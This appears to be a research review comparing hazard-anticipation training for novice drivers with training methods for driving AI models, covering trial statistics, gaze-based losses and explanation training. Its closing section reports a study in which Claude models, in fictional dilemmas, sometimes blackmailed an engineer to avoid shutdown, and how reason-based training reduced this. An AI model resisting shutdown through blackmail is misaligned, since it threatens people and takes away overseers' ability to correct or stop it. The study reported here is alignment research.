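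The main measure of safety on the road is how often drivers brake hard in their first two months of driving alone. Self-reported crashes are a secondary outcome. The trial is large enough to detect a 20% reduction in hard braking, but with about 333 people in each group it has little chance of detecting a realistic reduction in crashes. The protocol states that ACCEL has already been shown to reduce crash risk and cites the Californian trial among its evidence, but that trial tested only RAPT and found no overall reduction.

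To account for people who don't finish their training, Walshe and colleagues plan not only to compare everyone as assigned but also to estimate the effect on those who comply. In its simplest form, this estimate divides the difference between the groups by the share who did the training, so a 2% reduction with 10% take-up becomes a 20% reduction among the people trained. The uncertainty also becomes ten times as large, so correcting for incomplete take-up can't make up for a trial that is too small.

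The protocol also mentions an American trial of ordinary driver training from the early 1980s, the DeKalb study. Its researchers concluded that training did not reduce crashes overall, but a later analysis found 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months. If hazard training has an effect of about that size, neither of the new trials is likely to detect it in crash counts.

### What a gain in test score is worth

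The Californian trial offers a way to estimate how much of a gain on a test carries over to the road. Before training, drivers missed 7.02 of the nine hazards, and afterwards they missed 2.23, which is 68% fewer. If trained drivers had missed 68% fewer hazards on the road as well, and the 45% or so of novices' crashes that the *HazAPP* protocol links to missed hazards had fallen in proportion, their total crashes would have fallen by

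$$0.68 \times 0.45 \approx 31\%$$

The actual reduction was 8%, and the optimistic end of the range was 24%, so the test score probably exaggerated how much safer the drivers had become. The best guess is that about a quarter of the gain carried over, but the data are compatible with anything from none of it to three-quarters. This estimate is crude because hazards on the road differ in how often they lead to crashes, and the 45% is also uncertain.

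Trainees who scored higher on the final test did not have significantly fewer crashes either. The correlation was −0.025, which looks like no relationship at all. But most drivers don't crash in a given year, and what happens to those who do is largely luck, so even a useful skill would have only a tiny correlation with crashes. If drivers average $\lambda$ crashes a year, a correlation of $r$ means that a driver who scores one standard deviation higher has a crash rate that differs by a fraction of about $r/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Here that is

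$$\frac{-0.025}{\sqrt{0.082}} \approx -0.09$$

or 9% fewer crashes for a driver who finds about two more hazards. The uncertainty runs from 22% fewer to 5% more. So the trial did not show that scores predict crashes, but it did not show that they are useless.

Scores on the opening test correlated even less with crashes (0.001 across both groups). Thomas and colleagues note that they did not design either test to predict crashes, and that experienced drivers often do no better than novices at clicking on hazards with a mouse. They included the tests mainly to check that trainees were paying attention.

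Results on other tests are somewhat linked to crashes. NHTSA cites research in which new drivers who failed a hazard perception test when they got their licence were more likely to crash over the next year. The American Academy of Pediatrics reports a study of almost 17,000 drivers under 25 in Ohio who took a simulated driving test when they applied for a licence. The group with "major issues with dangerous behavior" had a crash risk 11% above average.

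That is a modest difference for the group that did worst on a test of general driving skill. If poor skill caused all of these drivers' extra risk, training that brought them up to the average would reduce their crashes by about 10% ($1 - 1/1.11$). The benefit could be smaller, because people who do badly on such a test may also be more impulsive or drive in worse conditions, and a course that raises their score won't necessarily change either.

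The value of a higher score therefore depends on the test. A gain on the scenes used in training mainly shows that the learner was attentive. A gain on unfamiliar scenes, without more false alarms, is evidence of a skill that could carry over to the road. If the learner also brakes hard less often in everyday traffic, it is more likely that the skill has carried over. None of these results gives a reliable estimate of how many crashes the training will prevent.

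People who train driving agents can get that estimate more easily, at least in simulation. They can give every copy of an agent the training, so low take-up doesn't dilute the result, and they can run enough drives to count collisions directly. For an agent that collides on 19% of its test drives, detecting a 2% reduction would take about 166,000 drives with the training and as many without it, which a simulator can provide.

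## Teaching a learner where to look

RAPT, the short computer course from the Californian trial, had no clear effect on crashes overall, but it does change where new drivers look, even on real roads and months later. Similarly, engineers have recorded where people look and used the recordings to influence which parts of an image a driving agent relies on. This has raised the agents' scores, but no published result appears to show that it makes them better at anticipating latent hazards.

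### How RAPT corrects a driver's guesses

*Evaluation of PC-Based Novice Driver Risk Awareness* (Fisher, 2008) describes how the course developed. In the early versions, the learner sees a road scene from above and drags yellow ovals onto places that could hide something relevant to the car's path, and red circles onto places that a driver should keep watching. If a hedge hides a pavement, the oval belongs behind the hedge and the circle beside it, where a cyclist would come into view. The next screen marks the areas the driver cannot see from the car and explains what could come out of them. Another screen gives the correct positions and the reasons for them.

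The overhead view shows the hidden area, but a driver has to recognise the same place from behind the wheel, so the third version, RAPT-3, adds photographs taken on the approach to the hedge. Each appears for three seconds, and the learner clicks where they would look. The learner then sees an overhead view and an explanation before going through the photographs again. A learner who misses the critical spot goes back to the explanation and gets up to four attempts. The nine scenes take 30 to 45 minutes.

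The hedge is a real one in Amherst, Massachusetts. The researchers watched 20 drivers pass it, and none stopped at the stop line or looked right at the hedge.

### Near and far transfer

In the first simulator study (Pollatsek et al., 2006), people trained only with overhead views looked at the critical place in 57.7% of risky scenes, compared with 35.4% for untrained people. Fisher gives separate results for near and far transfer in the later studies. The table shows how often drivers looked at the critical place.

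| Course and test | Near: trained | Near: untrained | Far: trained | Far: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT-2, simulator, about four days later | 51.8% | 28.8% | 53.1% | 27.1% |
| RAPT-3, simulator | 77.4% | 35.7% | 76.8% | 44.2% |
| RAPT-3, real roads, same day | 72.7% | 34.6% | 46.0% | 28.1% |

The last row comes from a study of 24 students, also published by Pradhan and colleagues in 2009. The students drove a 16-mile route with an instructor beside them. All had held a licence for at least a year, so they were not complete beginners.

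The near transfer result on real roads is probably inflated, because four of the five scenes were at the very places photographed for the course, and a driver could have done well by recognising the place. The far transfer scenes were also fairly close to the training. One was a truck parked just before a crosswalk, where 28.8% of trained drivers and 4.2% of untrained drivers looked at the right place. The course had used a hedge instead of a truck, but in both cases the danger is a pedestrian coming out from behind something, so this is arguably near transfer. At a partly hidden driveway, untrained drivers looked at the right place more often than trained drivers (36.4% against 20.0%), but with 12 drivers in each group, a single scene is weak evidence.

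Taylor and colleagues provide a better test, because their route was in another town and its scenes did not resemble the photographs. Trained novices looked correctly 65.8% of the time right after the course and 61.9% about eight months later. Averaged over both drives, they outscored untrained novices by 24.0 percentage points in near transfer and 16.0 in far transfer. Only 28 novices completed both drives, but the result suggests that the trained novices had learned more than the appearance of specific street corners. They still did worse than experienced drivers, who scored 81.6%.

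To check whether trained drivers simply looked around more, Fisher's team also counted sideways glances on stretches of the Amherst route with no obvious risk. Trained drivers glanced left in 52.7% of the scenes that called for it and on 27.9% of the harmless stretches, compared with 27.3% and 18.2% for untrained drivers. Glances to the right followed the same pattern. If a glance counts as a "yes", the discrimination measure $d'$ roughly doubles with training, from about 0.35 to 0.72. So the course did make drivers look around somewhat more in general, but most of the increase was in scenes that called for a glance.

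The results also help to explain why novices fail to look. Fisher argues that they aren't just too busy controlling the car to check for a danger they know about, since the trained drivers had the same car to control and still looked. Less than an hour of clicking on photographs can't have made the trained drivers much better at steering, but it may have made the danger quicker to recognise, so that checking for it took less effort.

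*Evaluation of an Updated Version of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Korbelak and colleagues, 2017) tested a version that replaced the photographs with video in which the learner can look left and right. The study enrolled 205 people, and the control group watched a video on car maintenance. On a short drive through town, trained novices looked at 82.6% of the places they should have, compared with 63.8% for the control group. Among experienced drivers in their twenties, the figures were 84.1% with the course and 72.7% without it. After a month, scores on the computer test had partly fallen back, but the researchers did not repeat the drive.

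Some of these drivers also said aloud what they were seeing and thinking. Trained and untrained drivers mentioned almost the same number of hazards, and what they mentioned had very little to do with where they looked. A driver can evidently check the edge of a hedge without mentioning it, so spoken commentary is a poor substitute for eye tracking here.

### Other ways of changing where people look

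Members of the laboratory that developed RAPT took part in all of these studies. A team at the University of Iowa had less success with two other computer courses. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Simulator-Based Evaluation of Two Hazard Anticipation Training Programs for Novice Drivers* (2020) reports on 109 teenagers who drove a simulator within about two weeks of getting their licences and again six weeks later. Each drive had 15 potential hazards, including a crosswalk behind a parked vehicle. Trained teenagers improved in many scenes, but usually not significantly more than untrained ones did.

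The researchers warn that they could have missed a real effect because the teenagers differed so much from one another, so this result is not evidence that the courses don't work. It is still a good reason not to assume that another hazard course will do what RAPT does. The untrained group was valuable because without it, the researchers could have credited the courses with improvements that happened anyway.

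*Effects of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour* (Lawrence and Radhakrishnan, 2026) had no such group. Thirty novice drivers in India spent ten days on computer attention tasks, a driving game or supervised driving. Before and after, they watched a driving video while a webcam tracked their eyes. Overall they spent less time looking at the dashboard after training and more at mirrors, signs and pedestrians, though some of this change could have come from seeing the test video a second time. The order in which they looked at things hardly changed. At a parked truck, a driver needs to look at the right place soon enough, and total time spent looking at pedestrians doesn't measure that.

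People can also pick up gaze habits without an explanation. Mackenzie and Harris (2015), in *Utilising gaze training paradigms and cognitive tasks to train efficient visual behaviour*, showed novices videos of experienced drivers' eye movements. The novices then scanned more widely and used their mirrors more in a simulator, and still did so six months later. Scanning more widely is useful, but it is a more general habit than knowing where to look for a particular hazard. Of the human experiments, this one is closest to training an agent on recorded gaze.

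### Hiding misleading inputs from an agent

A policy already receives the whole camera image, so teaching it where to look means changing which parts of the image affect its actions. The earliest remedies for causal confusion did this by hiding some of the policy's inputs. ChauffeurNet, a driving policy from 2018, received the car's own past motion as an input, and its developers removed that input at random during training, as Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*. Because the policy sometimes had to act without knowing its past motion, it couldn't succeed by always continuing what it was doing.

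Object-aware regularization (OREO), from 2021, does something similar with images. A separate network divides the image into regions and gives similar-looking regions the same code. Training then hides all the regions that share a randomly chosen code, so the policy can't depend too heavily on any one kind of object. Unlike ChauffeurNet, whose developers had to choose which input to hide, OREO works without anyone knowing which object is misleading. But it also hides useful objects, including the truck, and gives the policy no information about which objects matter.

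### Turning gaze into a training loss

Gaze can supply that information. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eyes as they played Atari games and drove in the CARLA simulator. For each image $i$, they built a mask that is bright where the person looked:

$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\; \mathcal{N}\big((x_{i+j},\,y_{i+j}),\; \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

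Each term is a round blob centred on the point $(x_{i+j}, y_{i+j})$ where the person looked $j$ frames later, or earlier if $j$ is negative. $\gamma$ sets the size of the blob. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, blobs from more distant frames are fainter and wider. The sum includes past frames because people remember what they have just seen, and future frames because people's eyes often move to something that was already important. Rescaling the sum to run from 0 to 1 gives the mask $g_i$.

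The network's image-processing layers, $\psi$, produce a grid of activations. GABRIL averages their sizes at each position, rescales the result and enlarges it to match the image. This step, $\phi$, gives a rough map of which parts of the image the network responds to most. The training loss adds the difference between that map and the mask to the ordinary cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \big\rVert^2$$

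Here $o_i$ is the image, $N$ is the number of images, $M$ is the number of points in each mask, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight gaze gets. The trained policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

The Atari data covered 15 games and 1,160 minutes of play. In one version of each game, the researchers showed the previous action on the screen, which had ruined the cloned Pong player's performance. They trained eight copies of each policy and ran each copy 100 times. The table gives the average gain in score over behavioural cloning for GABRIL and some of the alternatives.

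| Method | Ordinary screen | Previous action shown |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Predicting gaze as a second output (GRIL) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Penalising only neglect of places the person looked at (CGL) | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Using gaze to decide what to hide (GMD) | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Hiding objects at random, without gaze (OREO) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL and GMD together | 22.7% | 32.7% |

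With the ordinary screen, hiding objects at random helped as much as GABRIL did and didn't require gaze recordings. GABRIL did better than random hiding when there was an obvious false cue to ignore, but it removed only part of the harm. Going by the published scores, showing the previous action lowered the cloned policies' scores by about 30% on average and the GABRIL policies' scores by about 22%.

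For driving, the researchers chose the ten of Bench2Drive's 44 tasks most likely to cause causal confusion and collected 71 minutes of demonstrations. GABRIL's driving score, which accounts for progress along the route, collisions and other faults, was 8.2% higher than cloning's on familiar routes and 8.5% higher with unfamiliar weather and lighting. The paper's headline gains of 179% for Atari and 76% for driving are much larger because they compare GABRIL's improvement over cloning with that of the next best method.

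The driving result is also less certain than the Atari one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one driving policy per method, and Codevilla and colleagues had found that policies trained on the same data can develop different faults by chance. In two Atari games, the method still worked reasonably well with gaze for only 20% of the data. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that it does not address policies that copy their own past actions. A mask can steer a network away from a dashboard light but not from the car's speed or recent motion, which have no position in the image.

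### Using the agent's own perception

Huang and colleagues used a different method, perception-guided self-supervision, which needs no gaze recordings. Their driving system detects lanes and other road users, and predicts where those road users will go. These outputs become training targets for the planned path. The system learns to choose the lane where the expert ended up. If the expert's path runs close to the middle of that lane, points on the centreline replace the expert's points as targets, on the theory that small deviations are mostly noise. Training also penalizes any planned path that would overlap with another road user's predicted position.

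On Bench2Drive, the system completed 48.64% of routes successfully and had a driving score of 78.08, compared with 15.00% and 42.35 for VAD-Base, the older system it builds on. To measure how much the new targets contributed, the researchers also trained their own network by imitation alone. That version succeeded 14.89% of the time in merging and overtaking scenes, and adding all the new targets raised this to 54.17%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the training method.

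These targets may not help at the truck, however, and could do harm. An undetected pedestrian has no predicted position, so a path that passes close to the truck's front edge at full speed incurs no penalty. The centreline rule could also erase part of a good demonstration. If a careful driver moves half a metre left to leave room for someone stepping out, and that is within the matching distance, training moves the path back to the middle of the lane. The driver's slowing should mostly survive, because each replacement point is the one nearest to the expert's position at that moment.

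### Whose gaze to record, and when

Gaze recordings can teach a policy to check the truck's edge only if the recorded drivers checked it. In Pradhan's simulator, fewer than three in ten drivers in their twenties did. GABRIL doesn't require the expert to be an average driver, so an engineer could train the demonstrators with RAPT first. Thomas and colleagues found that even experienced drivers looked at more of the right places after RAPT.

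The mask also favours places where people look for a long time. Suppose a driver glances at the truck's edge for three frames and otherwise looks straight ahead. With the $\alpha$ used for driving (0.8) and a long window, the edge gets about 29% of the mask's total weight in the middle of the glance, but less than 4% ten frames later, when the driver may only just be starting to brake. RAPT's researchers instead defined the stretch of road on which a driver needed to look and the place to look at, and usually counted a single fixation as enough. An engineer could likewise give extra weight to a brief glance at a critical place throughout the approach.

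Experts also look at things that don't matter. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded whole recordings in which the driver was distracted. Combining the gaze of several drivers on the same road would reduce the influence of one driver's interest in a billboard. Neither step helps with a misleading cue that nearly everyone looks at, such as the brake lights of the car ahead.

The opposite problem arises when a driver notices the truck in peripheral vision and slows down without looking directly at it. The mask is then dark at the truck, so GABRIL's loss discourages the network from responding to what made the driver slow. The RAPT road studies treated a view blocked by a van or a pedestrian as missing data, not as a failure to look. An agent's training could likewise treat dark parts of the mask as unknown. CGL does roughly this by penalising the network only for ignoring places where the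 person looked. It gained almost nothing in the Atari tests, perhaps because it does not penalise the network for relying on a false cue.

In a simulator, an engineer could avoid some of these problems by copying RAPT more directly. The simulator has the position of every object, so it can calculate which parts of the road the car's camera cannot see. It could then mark the edge of each hidden area that matters, even if no driver looked there, much as RAPT does with its red circles.

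### Telling a real gain from a convincing map

Banayeeanzade and colleagues show images of a GABRIL policy waiting to turn left, with strong activation on a bicycle and the oncoming cars. The cloned policy's map is harder to interpret. But GABRIL's loss trains the network to produce maps that look like human gaze, so we would expect a sensible map even if the layers that choose the action ignored the bicycle. Similarly, a learner can score well on the scenes used in a RAPT lesson by remembering where to click.

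A more convincing check is to remove the bicycle and see whether the policy turns. Engineers can also train another policy on the same images with masks taken from unrelated moments. If this policy improves as much as the one with the correct masks, the benefit came from adding any extra loss rather than from where the experts looked. The GABRIL experiments do not include this comparison.

Huang and colleagues report a 55.00% success rate in emergency braking scenes, compared with 18.64% for VAD, but they don't give separate results for latent hazards. A policy can succeed in these scenes by braking quickly once the danger appears. The evidence that training helps a learner check for a danger that hasn't appeared yet therefore comes from people, and even that evidence is clearer for near transfer than for far transfer.

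Engineers can test an agent for the same skill by again comparing how much it slows for a truck that hides a crosswalk and for one that hides nothing. If gaze training has taught the agent to anticipate, the difference in slowing should be larger than in a policy trained on mismatched masks.

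## Teaching a learner to explain and predict

A driver who looks at the front edge of a parked truck also has to realise that someone could step out from behind it. Some training exercises teach this by having drivers describe what they expect to happen. This practice makes people respond to hazards sooner and may also lead them to take fewer risks. Engineers have similarly trained driving models to write an explanation or a predicted danger along with each action. The models learn to write good explanations, but their driving often stays the same, and where it does change, they may only have become more cautious in general.

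### Saying what might happen

In commentary training, a driver watches a video of traffic and says what they are looking for, monitoring and expecting. They then compare their commentary with an expert's on the same video. For example, a novice might mention only an oncoming car, while the expert adds that a truck hides part of the crosswalk. The novice then learns what they missed, which an uneventful drive would not have revealed.

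*A brief and unsupervised online intervention improves performance on a validated test* (Horswill, Hill and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of this training, done online without an instructor. The 93 drivers knew that nobody was checking how seriously they took the exercise, and they got no reward for doing well. Trained drivers responded to hazards half a standard deviation faster than untrained drivers in clips from the official test that Queensland uses for licensing. This means the average trained driver was faster than about 69% of untrained drivers. If the groups were of similar size, the true difference could be from about 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations.

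Scores on the Queensland test predict crashes, so they are a better measure than clicks on the scenes used in a lesson. But people would also press the button sooner if they had only become readier to respond. The participants had also volunteered for a study, and the British trial showed how few new drivers may open an optional course at home. The training combined speaking with hearing an expert, so we can't tell from the result which of them helped.

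The other common exercise stops a video just as a hazard starts to develop and asks what happens next. Wu and colleagues used this format as a test, and Horswill's six-week course improved drivers' predictions of this kind. When the video resumes, the learner finds out whether the prediction was right, so the exercise doesn't need an expert. But this feedback can be misleading for latent hazards. If nobody steps out from behind the truck, a learner who predicted a pedestrian seems wrong. An expert's commentary can mention the possible pedestrian whether or not one appears. Instructors who use paused videos could get the same benefit by asking learners for everything that might plausibly happen and discussing the answers before playing the rest.

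What drivers say can also differ from where they look, as the trial of the updated RAPT course showed.

### Skill and risk-taking

Drivers who become better at predicting danger might use the skill to drive faster. McKenna, Horswill and Alexander (2006), in *Does anticipation training affect drivers' risk taking?*, tested this in three experiments with video-based driving simulations. In the first, hazard perception training reduced novices' risk-taking. The second suggested that the training had specifically improved people's hazard perception rather than made them more cautious in general. The third compared advanced police drivers with other police drivers and found the same pattern. Police forces presumably choose who gets advanced training, so that comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one. Drivers also face no danger when they take risks in a video simulation, so the results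 may not apply fully to real roads.

Training that makes an agent slow down raises the same question. Comparing a truck that hides a crosswalk with one that hides nothing can help answer it.

### Explanations taken from an expert program

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a driving model that writes a short commentary before each action. It has about a billion parameters, takes camera images as input and drives in the CARLA simulator. The expert it imitates is a privileged program that sets its speed based on what is ahead, such as a slower car, a red light or a pedestrian. The researchers recorded which object determined the expert's speed at each moment and used templates to turn the record into a sentence. A typical label gives the action and the reason, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing.

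Such a label gives the real cause of the expert's speed, which nobody can guarantee for a human commentary. But it can include only what the expert's rules respond to. If the expert has no rule about hidden crosswalks, the commentary at the truck will describe keeping the same speed. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian who is still outside the camera's view, the label will mention someone who is not in the picture. A model trained on many labels like that could learn to report pedestrians who aren't there.

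SimLingo learned to comment well. Another language model compared its commentary with the reference sentences and scored it 79, while general models from the same family, without this training, scored between 15 and 25. Renz and colleagues tested whether the commentary improved the driving by training versions with different amounts of language data and running them in closed loop on Bench2Drive.

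| Training data | Driving score | Routes completed without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 84.67 | 64.70% |
| Driving and commentary | 84.55 | 65.00% |
| Driving, commentary and questions about the scene | 84.41 | 64.85% |
| All of these and alternative instructions | 85.07 | 67.27% |

Commentary and questions made no difference. Even the gain in the last row is small compared with the variation between training runs. The full model did slightly better when it wrote its commentary before acting than when it skipped it (67.27% against 64.84%), but the difference was not statistically significant either.

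One likely reason is that the camera image is enough to predict the expert's action, so a model can ignore the words. The alternative instructions in the last row were meant to prevent this. Renz and colleagues took one moment from a drive, simulated several possible futures and paired each with an instruction, such as speeding up, changing lane or even driving into an object. Because the image was the same every time, the model had to use the words to plan the right path. This raised the share of instructions the model followed in open-loop tests from about 25% to 73%.

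Training can therefore make a driving model's actions depend on language. The model still has to produce the right words by itself when it reaches the truck, and following instructions does not teach it to do that.

### Predicting dangers that are still hidden

*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) introduces PotentialRiskQA, a dataset made for this purpose. It contains 523 driving scenes, each with a visible sign of a danger that is still hidden. For example, a car ahead may brake for an obstacle that the following driver cannot see. The sign typically appears 1.6 seconds before the danger does. The model receives five frames from the two seconds before that point, so it has to infer the danger.

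Two experts who had seen what happened summarised the danger in each scene. Three AI models then used the summary to draft, check and revise a longer answer. Each answer describes the scene, identifies the warning sign, predicts the danger, suggests how to drive and ends with a simple command, such as "slow down and stay in lane". Experts checked a tenth of the answers and had 3.8% of those redone.

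Liu and colleagues trained seven general-purpose models, first on other driving data and then on PotentialRiskQA. Another AI model scored their answers from 0 to 1 against the experts' account. The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter model trained either on complete answers alone ("whole answers") or on complete answers plus separate practice at each of the five steps ("answers and steps").

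| What the score measures | Before training | Whole answers | Answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hidden danger | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.389 |
| Avoiding unsupported claims of danger | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.261 |
| Recommending a good action | 0.595 | 0.721 | 0.807 |

Practising the steps separately seems to help, particularly against invented dangers, though 0.261 is still a poor score. In all seven models, the recommended actions improved far more than the identification of the danger, and in five the gain in identification was no larger than the margin of error of about 0.1.

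The results for the 55 scenes with hidden crosswalks and junctions are especially relevant to the truck. After training, the model's score for identifying the danger in these scenes fell from 0.406 to 0.291, even though most of them had been in its training data, while its score for recommended actions rose from 0.559 to 0.754. It had apparently learned that slowing down is usually a good answer, but not why these scenes were dangerous. The researchers found that it often misjudged how the car was approaching the crossing, especially at higher speeds.

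Every scene in PotentialRiskQA leads to a collision or near-collision. The scoring penalises unnecessary braking, but without harmless scenes it can't measure whether a model would also slow down when there is no hazard.

A separate test offers some evidence against that worry. Liu and colleagues connected the model's internal activations to a small path planner and tested it on the open-loop NAVSIM benchmark, where the overall score rose from 67.1 to 71.1. The planned paths had fewer collisions and made more progress along the route, so the planner was not avoiding collisions just by driving more slowly. However, the model was also trained on other driving data, which could explain some of the gain. The planner also did not take the model's sentences as input, so the result is evidence for training on explanations but not for having a car write them as it drives.

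### What counterfactual explanations change

A counterfactual explanation describes how events would have gone if something had been different, for example that the collision would not have happened if the van had stayed in its lane. Some developers train driving models on such explanations, hoping to teach them about causes. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Hayeon Oh and Donghwan Lee investigated what models learn from these explanations.

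Five open models with one to seven billion parameters trained on dashcam videos with and without accidents. Each model learned to report whether there was an accident and whether the filming car was involved, to describe the scene, and then to choose whether the car should stop, slow down or keep its speed. A second version of each model also learned to write a counterfactual explanation before choosing.

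The explanations made all five models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that called for it, up from 21.7%. But it kept its speed in only 45.1% of the cases where that was right, down from 59.3%. The signal detection measure used for human drivers, $d'$, can separate caution from skill. In the table, $d'$ is calculated from the models' accuracy at recognising accidents, and each cell gives the result first without and then with counterfactual explanations.

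| Model | Accidents recognised | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 47.5% → 60.3% | 35.6% → 49.4% | 0.31 → 0.28 |
| InternVL2-2B | 38.8% → 54.3% | 25.9% → 33.9% | 0.36 → 0.52 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 53.1% → 56.1% | 34.1% → 36.8% | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.6% → 67.4% | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 47.9% → 72.3% | 46.7% → 71.3% | 0.03 → 0.03 |

Four of the five models became more likely to report an accident but no better at telling whether one had happened. The fifth, InternVL2-2B, improved somewhat at this. McKenna and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in people, whose training improved hazard perception specifically.

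The shift towards caution persisted when Oh and Lee trained two of the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. To look for signs that the explanations influence the decisions, they also removed the explanations from the reference answers. The models trained with explanations predicted the remaining text less well than the other versions did. This suggests that the decisions depended partly on the explanations, although a model may also do worse simply because the text lacks a part that was present in training.

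Next they estimated which parts of the image each word of the models' answers depended on, and compared those parts with the object that caused the accident. For Qwen's decisions, the overlap score was 32.1 out of 100 both with and without counterfactual explanations. InternVL2.5-1B's score rose only from 14.9 to 16.5 with them.

They then hid parts of the frames before the collision and counted how often this changed the decision. People changed their decisions mostly when the object that caused the accident was hidden. The models changed theirs about equally often whatever was hidden. Without counterfactual explanations, Qwen changed its decision 45.7% of the time when the cause was hidden, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 45.8% when a piece of background was hidden. With explanations, the figures were 52.4%, 54.6% and 51.9%.

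So Qwen was already insensitive to causes, and the explanations did not correct this. The test could also miss a weak tendency to rely on the right object, because the model is so unstable that its answer changes nearly half the time when some background is removed.

Oh and Lee suspect the training is at fault because it rewards the right text without connecting it to the right part of the image. In *INSIGHT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make that connection by training a model to explain the most likely hazard in a picture and point to it. They used 1,000 images, nearly all marked by one person, and training brought both the model's explanations and the locations it pointed to closer to that person's. They did not test whether this improves driving.

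Oh and Lee tested small models, and they caution that closed or specialised models may behave differently. Their results are good evidence that a model can give a convincing explanation without understanding the scene any better, but they do not prove that explanations can never help.

### When extra caution is worth having

A more cautious model could be safer even if it cannot identify the hazards it is avoiding. Many drivers pass parked trucks too fast, and a policy that slows down beside every parked truck would hit fewer pedestrians than one that copies those drivers. If the training makes a model stop in twice as many of the situations that call for stopping, a developer might reasonably not mind how it does so.

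Whether this is a good trade depends on how common real danger is and how much a false alarm costs. With counterfactual explanations, Qwen recognised 14.7 more accidents per 100 videos with one and raised 16.8 more false alarms per 100 videos without one. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is dangerous and that the model performs equally well on the road. The number of extra false alarms for each extra danger it recognises is then

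$$\frac{0.168 \times 0.999}{0.147 \times 0.001} \approx 1{,}100$$

It may be acceptable to have 1,100 false alarms for each serious injury avoided if a false alarm means easing off the accelerator for two seconds, but if it means braking hard on a fast road, the car could cause more crashes than it prevents. Oh and Lee's results suggest that false alarms are a practical problem. On ordinary driving videos, versions of Qwen trained with counterfactual explanations chose to stop or slow 61 to 69% of the time, compared with 12 to 25% for the other versions.

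This kind of caution also doesn't help when the safe response is to move over. Oh and Lee compared planned paths from models trained with and without counterfactual explanations on an existing driving dataset. In the 1,676 cases where the recorded car moved sideways by at least half a metre, the model trained without explanations planned such a move 18.9% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 5.6% of the time. A careful driver passing the truck may need to move left by about that much. Because most recorded driving is nearly straight, a model that rarely moves sideways can still have a low average error, so a developer could mistake fewer sideways moves for an improvement.

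### Correct answers and good paths

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that answer causal questions correctly also plan better paths. They gave ten driving models and three general-purpose models 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have started moving if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing.

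Across 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the planned path was −0.1. A strong negative correlation would have meant that models with better answers also tended to plan better paths. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this result alone is weak evidence that answering and planning are unrelated. The models also differ in size, training and design, which could hide a link between reasoning and planning within each model.

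A more direct test is to change a model's explanation and check whether its planned path changes. Chembu and colleagues did this on one scene, replacing the models' own reasoning with explanations that called for conflicting actions. Alpamayo-1.5 planned the same path whichever explanation it received, and so did OpenREAD whenever it had the images. One scene can't establish how these models usually behave, but it shows that a model can write an explanation and then plan a path without using it.

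The researchers also described a change to the scene in words and asked the models for a new path. Most models either stuck close to their original plan or overreacted, but WiseAD adjusted its paths in proportion to the change. WiseAD's score on the questions was among the worst, at 39.4%, so a model that responds sensibly to a described change may still be poor at explaining causes.

SimLingo answered only 34.0% of the questions correctly. The test is harsh for a model trained entirely on simulated images, and any answer the scoring software could not read counted as wrong.

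The benchmark is also limited for latent hazards because its categories cover only visible objects. It usefully separates objects that affect the car now from "dormant" ones that could soon do so, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and from "distractors" that have no plausible effect. But one of the paper's examples of a distractor is a vehicle parked on the shoulder near a crosswalk. If such a vehicle hid part of the crosswalk, a model that treated it as relevant would be right about the danger but could lose marks. Those scenes should be relabelled before the benchmark is used to test hazard anticipation.

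### Reasons in a language model's training

Training on reasons has worked better in one case outside driving. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had found that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this.

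They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to similar dilemmas, using extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it now tended to explain why. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

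In another training set, less like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to act for itself. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) from this set improved the test score as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. It also led to better results on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour in other situations, where the test-like dilemmas produced no comparable gain.

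The quality of the reasons mattered too. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, so talking about ethical dilemmas was not enough.

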